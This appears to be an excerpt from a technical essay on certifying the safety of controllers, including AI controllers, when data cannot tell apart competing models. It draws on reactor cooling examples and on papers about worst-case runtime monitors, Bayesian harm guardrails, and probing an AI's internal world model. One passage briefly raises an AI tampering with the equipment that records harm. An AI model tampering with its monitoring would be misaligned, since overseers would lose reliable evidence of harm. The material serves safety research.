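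Suppose x is a heater's deviation from its target temperature and u is the controller's change to the heating. The next deviation is a × x + b × u, with a and b unknown. In the only recorded step, the deviation was 1 degree, the controller set u to −1, and the next deviation was exactly 0. So a − b = 0, and any equal values of a and b fit the data. But the rule u = −x turns every deviation x into (a − b) × x, which is 0 for all these pairs, so the engineers can certify the rule without knowing a or b.

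The data don't determine whether the temperature would settle without the controller. It would if a were 0.5, because each deviation would be half the one before, but not if a were 2. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), engineers can conclude that the true system has a property only if every system consistent with the data has it. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) studies the case in which only some of those systems have the property, so a worst-case proof fails.

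Runtime monitors can use the worst case too. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* learns an interval for each probability and reports the largest risk under any model that fits the intervals. In a benchmark where one robot watched another, a monitor with a single fitted model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the worst-case monitor almost never did. But taking the worst case over a set of models is safe only if the set contains the true one. When the researchers withheld some of the system's variables from the learner in a snakes-and-ladders benchmark, the worst-case monitor underestimated risks as well.

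### What the proof costs at the plant

Suppose that at 60 per cent of full power or less, natural convection can cool the reactor without either pump, and fails once in 1,000 times. The engineers are sure of everything except q, the probability that the backup starts. The worst value of q is 0, as in world B. The table gives the yearly probability of an accident.

| Action | Model A | World B | Certified figure |
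|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60 per cent power | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Shutdown | lower still | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

The specification allows 0.0001, so the engineers can certify 60 per cent power and shutdown but not full power. Their uncertainty about the backup therefore reduces the plant's output by 40 per cent.

If the plant sells $100 million of electricity a year at full power, the owners lose $40 million a year under the worst-case proof while the backup remains unproven. That gives them a reason to run a $10,000 test of the backup, which looked like a waste under Model A.

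### Exclude the danger, work around it or fall back

Wan and colleagues list three ways to deal with an unsafe hypothesis that observations can't rule out:

- **Exclude it by a design argument.** The engineers might store the backup in dry nitrogen and argue from chemistry that its bearings can't rust.
- **Use only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis.** At the plant, this means running at 60 per cent power.
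- **Switch to the fallback.** If convection could cool the reactor only after a shutdown, no power level would be safe under every hypothesis, and the plant would have to shut down.

The list is complete only if the rules forbid every action that is unsafe under any remaining hypothesis. Operators who are allowed to accept a small risk have other options.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on the overall risk when a gate admits only actions that are safe in every state it can't exclude. The probability of a violation is at most the probability that the gate ever excludes the true state plus the probability that the design-time proof fails. The limit holds whatever actions an AI proposes, so its developers can retrain or replace it without a new safety proof, though a worse AI makes the gate use the fallback more often.

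The first of these probabilities can easily be too large. If engineers have independent 95 per cent confidence intervals for 13 quantities, the probability that all 13 contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. Even a joint 95 per cent confidence set adds 0.05 to the upper bound on the risk, 500 times the risk the cooling plant's specification allows in a year.

That sum is pessimistic because it counts every wrongly excluded state as an accident. The engineers can avoid this by analysing a policy that includes the tests. Suppose the operators start the backup 37 times and go to full power only if every start succeeds. If the starts are independent, the probability that the backup passes and an accident then happens in a given year is q³⁷ × 0.01 × (1 − q). This probability is at most about 0.000098, reached when q is about 0.974, so the policy meets the specification for every q.

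In the last section, it took 299 successful starts to show with 95 per cent confidence that q was at least 0.99. The policy needs fewer because its guarantee averages over plants that pass the tests and plants that don't. A pump with a q of 0.974 has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and its plant would then run at more than twice the permitted risk. Owners who want assurance about their own pump still need the longer series of tests.

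### The fallback needs its own proof

Wan and colleagues assume that someone has already certified the fallback, and they don't discuss how. Proving the fallback safe would be hard at the cooling plant. A reactor keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if the main pump then failed and the backup had seized, the core would depend on convection for cooling, and the plant has never been in that state.

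Running at 60 per cent power also relies on convection. A closed valve that blocked the flow could therefore make both certified actions unsafe. The certified figures don't reflect this possibility, because convection nearly always works in every model the engineers considered.

### A certificate that averages over the hidden variable

Models can describe a hidden variable's behavior differently and still give the same value for every average used in a safety proof. Jing and Nakahira use such averages to build a certificate for systems whose full dynamics engineers can't identify.

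The certificate starts with a reference policy. Let V be the probability that the system stays safe for the rest of its run if it follows the reference policy from its current visible state. Let Q(u) be the same probability if it takes action u first. The controller may take u only if Q(u) is at least V. Suppose the reference policy picks with equal probability among three actions with Q values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Then V is their average, 0.8, and the controller may take the second or third action.

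The controller always has a permitted action, because the best Q can't be below the average. No permitted action lowers the expected value of V. If V starts above 0.8, then whenever the controller hands over to the reference policy, the system will stay safe from that point with probability at least 0.8.

Engineers still have to estimate Q, and logs of human decisions can give the wrong averages, as they did at the chemical plant. Jing and Nakahira suggest correcting them with a mediator, a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the action. Suppose the chemical plant's log also records the position of the feed valve. In 2 per cent of the batches for which the operators choose the low rate, the valve sticks open and the batch runs at the high rate. About 34.9 per cent of these batches overheat, because operators choose the low rate mainly for contaminated feed. When they choose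 the high rate, 2.3 per cent overheat. Weighting the two figures by how often the operators make each choice gives the true risk of imposing the high rate:

0.74 × 0.023 + 0.26 × 0.349 ≈ 0.108

This works only if the valve's faults are unrelated to the feed and the operators' choice affects the reactor only through the valve. The certificate also requires a reference policy that is safe enough from the start, and a hidden variable that depends only on the present visible state and not on its own past. A road's slipperiness may meet this last requirement if it varies randomly from place to place, but the backup pump's condition doesn't, because a pump that was seized yesterday is still seized today.

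In Jing and Nakahira's simulation of a car on a slippery road, the controller that met the 0.8 target used this certificate. The speed limit was 3 in four of every ten positions and 5 in the other six. Slipperiness ranged from 0 to 3, and at 3 even the hardest braking usually had no effect. Jing and Nakahira ran 100 simulations of 100 journeys each. They supplied the estimate of Q themselves, so the experiment tested the certificate but not the method of estimating Q from a log.

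### Bounds when a hidden cause influenced the log

Without a mediator, the chemical plant's log showed only that the risk of always using the high rate was between 1.7 and 27.7 per cent. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much hidden information influenced people's decisions. The limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which hidden information can change the odds of choosing an action. At the chemical plant, the odds of choosing the high rate were 9 to 1 for clean feed and 1 to 9 for contaminated feed, so the true factor is 81.

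Let p be the logged share of high-rate batches that overheated, about 0.023. For the batches the operators ran at the low rate, the odds of overheating at the high rate can be at most Γ times the logged odds. The share of these batches that would have overheated is therefore at most Γp/(Γp + 1 − p), which is 0.658 when Γ is 81. The risk over all batches is at most 0.74 × 0.023 + 0.26 × 0.658, which is about 0.188.

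| Assumed Γ | Highest possible risk of always using the high rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 81 | 18.8% |
| No limit | 27.7% |

The true risk is 10.8 per cent, so an engineer who assumed a Γ of 10 would certify a false figure. She can't determine from the log which Γ is right. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions, and also suggest finding the Γ at which the conclusion would change. If the owners could tolerate overheating in 5 per cent of batches, the conclusion would change at a Γ of about 6.

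A cruder method multiplies the logged risk by Γ, which here gives an upper limit of 188 per cent. The difference also mattered in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hidden information influenced the doctors' first decision about antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. For any Γ up to 5.6, the tighter bounds showed that starting antibiotics at once was better than withholding them. The cruder bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

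Hidden information distorts an analysis more when it influences every decision. Suppose a run succeeds if a hidden fair coin lands heads and fails if it lands tails, whatever actions are taken. At each step, an operator who can see the coin takes action 1 two-thirds of the time if it shows heads and one-third of the time if it shows tails, so Γ is only 4. But among runs in which the operator took action 1 ten times in a row, successes outnumber failures by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. A standard analysis of the log would estimate that always taking action 1 succeeds with probability nearly 1, when the true probability is one-half.

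*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that bounds allowing for hidden influence on every decision grow exponentially with the number of decisions and stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5.

Engineers can use such bounds to choose the policy with the best worst case, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does. That paper notes that it may be hard to find a single world where the worst case happens in every situation at once. Adding up separate worst cases can therefore make a policy look worse than it could be in any one world.

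### Specifications about readings

Engineers could instead avoid hidden quantities by writing a specification about readings alone, such as "the thermometer never reads above 350 degrees". The record would then show every violation. They also wouldn't need a worst case while the models remained equivalent, because equivalent models predict the same sensor readings. They would still need one for the coming year at the cooling plant, because the main pump might fail and the models might then no longer be equivalent.

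A proof of this kind guarantees only the readings, not the conditions they are supposed to reflect. If the thermometer sticks at 300 degrees, the plant still meets the specification while the core melts. At Three Mile Island, a specification requiring the indicator light to show a closed valve would have been met throughout the leak. Likewise, a specification requiring the vault's camera to show a diamond would have been met after the theft.

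*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* gives the example of an aircraft that must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on a runway. Its monitor receives only estimates of the vehicles' positions. The paper notes that engineers generally can't translate a specification about the real system into one about observations without losing precision.

Suppose the aircraft must stay at least 100 metres away and its estimates of the distance are never wrong by more than 20 metres. Requiring an estimated distance of at least 120 metres then guarantees a real distance of at least 100 metres, but the aircraft may abort landings at real distances of up to 140 metres. The engineers also have to justify the 20-metre figure, which the estimates alone can't confirm.

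### Can an honest set certify anything?

A set of models wide enough to include every serious possibility may leave almost nothing to certify. If the cooling plant's engineers add a model in which the backup has seized and a closed valve blocks convection, the certified figure for 60 per cent power rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, and no power level meets the specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds had a similar worry about cautious models. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses such bounds to choose treatments and acknowledges that the usefulness of its rules depends heavily on how wide the bounds are.

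Disagreement among the models in the set matters only if it affects whether an action is safe. At 60 per cent power, with convection working, the engineers don't need to know anything about the backup.

Wan and colleagues state this precisely for linear systems in their paper on designing tests. Engineers can certify an action if the quantity they must limit depends only on combinations of unknowns that they have measured. In the earlier heater example, readings of 20 degrees at a power of 10 determine the temperature at that power, even if g, the effect of each unit of power, could be any number.

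The same theorem also supports the objection. When some combination of the unknowns remains unmeasured, almost every quantity that engineers might want to limit depends on it at least partly. For the heater, this is true at every power except 10. If the engineers know nothing else about g, they can't certify even a power of 10.1.

But they usually know something. If they are sure that g is between 0 and 5, the temperature at any power above 10 is at most 20 + 5 × (u − 10). With a limit of 45 degrees, they can certify powers up to about 15, compared with 22.5 if they knew that g was 2. Changing the design can also reduce the loss from not knowing. If the cooling plant's owners improved convection enough to cool the reactor at 80 per cent power, they would halve the output they lose by not knowing whether the backup works.

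## Can assumptions, priors or a look inside the model settle what data cannot?

In the last section, the heater's engineers could certify powers up to about 15 because they knew, from evidence outside the readings, that g was between 0 and 5. Such information might come from a judgement about which models are likely, from the laws of physics or, when the controller is an AI, from its internal model. Each source depends on further claims, and it helps only if those claims are better supported than the ones they replace.

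### Why quiet years leave the odds unchanged

While two models are equivalent, an engineer's posterior odds (those she holds after seeing the readings) stay equal to her prior odds, as in the earlier example of odds of 20 to 1. If she puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the backup pump works, they are still 99 to 1 after any number of years without a main-pump failure. Her probability of an accident in the next year is:

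0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

That is eleven times the figure in the safety proof and slightly above the specification's limit of 0.0001. The plant meets the limit only if the odds are at least 110 to 1. She would therefore reject the plant, while a colleague who puts the odds at 150 to 1 would approve it.

In most statistical problems, such disagreements fade as data accumulate. If each observation is twice as likely under one model as under another, ten observations can overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1. But the two engineers at the plant can share every reading for decades and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

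### Bounds on harm from a list of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use priors more cautiously in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if it is too likely to cause harm, even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts, so they look for a plausible theory that predicts a high risk of harm.

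Their simplest rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. They prove that, after enough data, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on the list predict the same distribution of observations.

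Model A and world B break the last assumption while the main pump runs. Suppose the prior odds are 2,000 to 1 in favour of Model A. The product of probability and risk is then about 0.00001 for Model A and 0.000005 for world B, so the rule picks Model A and gives a risk of 0.00001. In world B, the rule gives the same figure until the main pump fails, although the actual risk is 0.01.

Another of their bounds doesn't need independent observations or distinct theories. It works as follows:

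1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction k of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Report the highest harm probability that any remaining theory predicts.

If k is less than β times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − β. The proof resembles the one for the betting monitor. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large, and the posterior is unlikely ever to become very small.

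With odds of 99 to 1 and β = 0.05, k must be below 0.0005 to protect the plant against world B. World B then stays on the shortlist, and the certified risk is 0.01, the same as in the worst-case proof. If the engineers set k at 0.02, they drop world B and certify a risk of 0.00001, and no reading reveals the error before the main pump fails. The prior now only determines which models enter the worst case. The engineers still have to set a minimum prior probability for a theory they can't identify. If nobody thought of a seized pump, that minimum is zero and no value of k works.

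Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions. Any action could cause an explosion and end the episode if its reward was too high. The agent's list of theories always included the true one. With k close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With k close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

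They also discuss a pair of theories that resembles the case of the diamond and the camera. In one, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that the recording equipment has registered harm. The odds between the theories stay at their prior value as long as the equipment works. If k is small enough, both theories probably stay on the shortlist, so an AI could avoid even a first act of tampering with the equipment, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

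### Is the simpler model more likely to be true?

Simplicity is one possible reason to prefer one equivalent model over another. A common way to turn simplicity into a prior is to count the bits needed to write down each model and halve the prior for every extra bit.

Engineers can hardly avoid preferring some models over others that fit the same data. Any record of past observations fits a model in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, and nobody could operate a plant while giving that model the same weight as models in which the laws stay the same. A simplicity prior gives very little weight to models with arbitrary exceptions in states the system has never visited.

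But the number of bits depends on the notation. Suppose that in a designer's notation it takes 10 extra bits to say that the backup has seized. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of a working pump, the yearly accident probability is about 0.00002, and the plant meets its limit. A maintenance crew's notation might have a short code for seizure that takes only 5 extra bits. The odds are then 32 to 1, the accident probability is about 0.0003, and the plant exceeds its limit. If the models predicted different readings, the data would soon outweigh a difference of 5 bits, but they predict the same readings, so no amount of data can do so.

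The simplest model may also leave out the dangerous exception. If coolant has always stayed between 280 and 310 degrees, a model in which cooling works the same way at every temperature is simpler than one that includes boiling. For Ariane 4's flights, "the software tolerates any velocity" was simpler than a rule with a velocity limit. In the coolant's case, the remedy is to require the model to explain more data. A theory of water that must also account for kettles and steam engines will include boiling, even if its author strongly prefers simple theories.

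Favoring simple theories can also make a guardrail too cautious. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

Simplicity is therefore a good reason to dismiss a pump that works only on Tuesdays, but rust is common, so simplicity is weak grounds for ruling it out. The engineers would do better to find out what happened to similar pumps. If 3 of 300 pumps had seized after standing idle for as long, that would be some evidence for prior odds of 99 to 1. The safety case would then depend on this pump being like the other 300, which the engineers can partly check by comparing the make, the age and the dampness of the building.

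### When actions and disturbances act as separate forces

Physical knowledge can help with individual counterfactuals, which experiments on average effects generally leave open. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance push on the system separately, as a boat's engine and an ocean current do. It then estimates what a different action would have done:

estimate = observed outcome + (model's prediction for the other action − model's prediction for the action taken)

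Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east of its starting point, so the current must have carried it 3 metres east. If it had headed east, it would have ended up an estimated 13 metres east.

This is exact if the current is the same everywhere. If it varies, a boat on another heading meets a slightly different current. Over a short step of length h, the drift is proportional to h and the error from this difference is proportional to h², so halving the step halves the drift but quarters the error. The paper proves that the typical error is at most 2Ch², where C is a bound on the size of these second-order effects. It also proves that, for short steps, no method with the same information has a noticeably better worst case.

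The experiments used images from simulators with hidden disturbances, where the researchers could replay an event with a different action. On four of them (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the world models alone explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same models explained 86 to 96 per cent. Even a predictor with a perfect model of the simulator, but without the observed outcome, explained only about 50 per cent. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the corrected models needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90 to 94 per cent.

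The researchers got the highest scores only when they applied the correction to physical quantities, such as positions, that they had decoded from the images. On the first four simulators, applying it directly to the image features gave 73 to 94 per cent.

The rule can fail badly if the disturbance changes the effect of the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 80 per cent of its command. The model predicts that a command of +10 will move a joint by +10, but the joint moves by +8. For a command of −10, the rule gives 8 + (−10 − 10) = −12, but the true answer is −8. The model's uncorrected prediction of −10 would have been closer. In the robot-hand experiment with this kind of fault, the correction reduced the explained variance from about 41 per cent to 11 per cent or less.

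Contact between objects causes a similar problem, because a small disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block. The rule scored 6, −16 and −44 per cent on three measures of the block's velocity, even with exact averages from the simulator. Predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20 to 39 per cent.

Ordinary records can sometimes show that the assumption is false. For example, if outcomes vary more after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance may be scaling the command. But records can't confirm it, because a strong interaction between action and disturbance can produce the same data as no interaction. According to the paper, confirmation has to come from knowing where the disturbance enters, from a simulator, or from trials that repeat the same disturbance.

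An engineer can look for that evidence by taking a motor apart or testing it on a bench, so this may be a good substitute for the original claim about what would have happened. But it doesn't help with the cooling plant's backup. A seized pump is an extreme case of a worn actuator, since it delivers none of the commanded output, and an engineer who applied the rule would use Model A to predict the effect of starting the pump.

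### Evidence from symmetry

Symmetry can extend evidence to states the system has never visited. If a robot has only pushed boxes north across a table, and the physics is the same in every direction, its records are also evidence about pushing boxes east. A world model respects this symmetry, or is *equivariant*, if rotating the starting state and the action rotates the prediction in the same way.

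Wang (2026) proves in *Certified World Models* that a world model with a symmetry makes equally large errors in every direction if the real dynamics share that symmetry and the model's internal representation preserves distances. Rotating the starting state rotates both the prediction and the true outcome, so the gap between them keeps its length. Engineers need to check only the basic symmetries, because the result extends to all their combinations. In one experiment, six basic symmetries covered 64 combinations.

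The theorem implies that the errors are equal, but they can still be large. If the model is off by 5 centimetres when the robot pushes north, it will also be off by 5 centimetres when the robot pushes east.

If the symmetry is only approximate, the guarantee weakens over time. In a chaotic system where a mismatch grows by 10 per cent a step, an initial mismatch of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 48 steps. Making the initial mismatch ten times smaller delays this by only about 24 steps.

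*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) combines symmetry with a statistical check on how many steps ahead a model can be trusted. The certified number of steps was never too high in 50 audits, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In a simulated tabletop task, an equivariant model calibrated in one sector of directions was never overconfident in the others. One ordinary model calibrated the same way was overconfident in 40 per cent of checks, which fell to 11 per cent when it was calibrated in four sectors. Another ordinary model was never overconfident but was certified for fewer steps.

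Gravity and contact with the table break the symmetry under most rotations, so the tabletop certificate covers only rotations about the vertical axis. Wang describes the method as an audit of situations like those sampled, not a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

Engineers can check whether a model is symmetric by running software, but this doesn't show that the world has the same symmetry. Suppose the cooling plant's two pumps are the same make, and Model A treats them as interchangeable. The main pump's long record would then count as evidence about the backup. But the main pump has been running for years while the backup has stood idle, so the two may behave differently. The software would still pass every symmetry check, and the engineers would have to start the backup to find out whether it behaves like the main pump.

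### What an agent's choices reveal about its world model

When the controller is a learned AI system, engineers may not know which world model guides its choices. They could try to infer the model from the controller's behaviour.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI that always makes the choice its internal model rates best. They assume the model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions in its training environment, and ask what outsiders can conclude about the AI's decisions elsewhere.

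In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients already had blood pressure at that level. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which contributes 0.2 to treatment 1's average lead across all patients. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure, so they could shift the lead by up to 0.6 in either direction. The AI's model could therefore put the lead anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and outsiders can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

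If the AI's model may also be wrong about the original environment, by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI learns that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but not what, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether the AI's model treats a decision as fair, in the sense that a patient would do equally well if they belonged to a different group.

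Outsiders can learn more by setting the AI well-chosen tasks, as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces*. To find the success probability that the AI's model assigns to an action, they offer the AI a choice between two goals, such as exactly six successes in nine tries or exactly seven. A good planner picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the AI picks seven successes over six, and also seven over eight, it is acting on a success probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

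More tries give a finer estimate. Let p be the true probability and n the number of tries, and suppose the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − s times the best possible. The estimate is then wrong by at most:

1 ÷ [2(n + 1)(1 − 2s)] + s × p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2s)

With 100 tries, s = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.008. With s = 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.037.

Lu and colleagues show why the guarantee applies only to the parts of the world where the agent performs well. An agent that plans badly in the real world behaves just like one that plans well in some other world. Suppose the best planner reaches each of a set of ten-stage goals 90 per cent of the time, and the agent reaches each one less than half as often. They prove that one could then construct a false model in which the agent's behaviour comes within 10 per cent of the best possible, even though the model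 gets the probability of some transition wrong by more than about 0.019.

The procedure determines which parts qualify by comparing the estimate with the true probability, or a reliable measurement of it. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay on transitions that had passed the check, but wandered in loops when its task depended on transitions that had failed. Engineers can therefore use the method to confirm that an AI has learned something they already know, but not to learn new facts, such as whether the backup pump starts.

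### Looking inside the network

Researchers can rule out some of the remaining internal models by examining the network directly, as they did when they found a street map inside the taxi model. The engineers might find that an AI controller at the cooling plant uses 0.999 as the probability that the backup pump starts. That would settle which model the controller uses, but the pump could still have seized. The taxi researchers could judge the network's map because they also had a map of Manhattan. The engineers have nothing comparable for the backup pump until someone starts it or opens its bearing housing.

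Inspecting the model could still show the engineers what to test. If the controller's plans depend heavily on the 0.999 and nobody can say where that figure came from, the engineers should do a test start before they study the main pump again. If the network doesn't seem to represent the condition of the bearings, its stated confidence probably doesn't account for rust.

Inspecting the network can also work like adding a sensor if the controller receives readings that the plant's log leaves out. For example, if the controller receives sound from a microphone in the pump hall, the network's internal state might reveal that a pump is rusty when someone turns its shaft by hand during maintenance.

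Inspection helps most when the untested claim is about the AI itself. For example, a safety proof might assume that the controller will hand over to the fallback whenever its own risk estimate exceeds a limit. Someone who watches only the controller's actions can't observe that estimate directly, but a probe inside the network could measure it. The proof would then depend on whether the probe reads the estimate correctly, including in emergencies the controller has never faced. Engineers can partly test this by feeding the network simulated emergencies, which is much safer than staging real ones.
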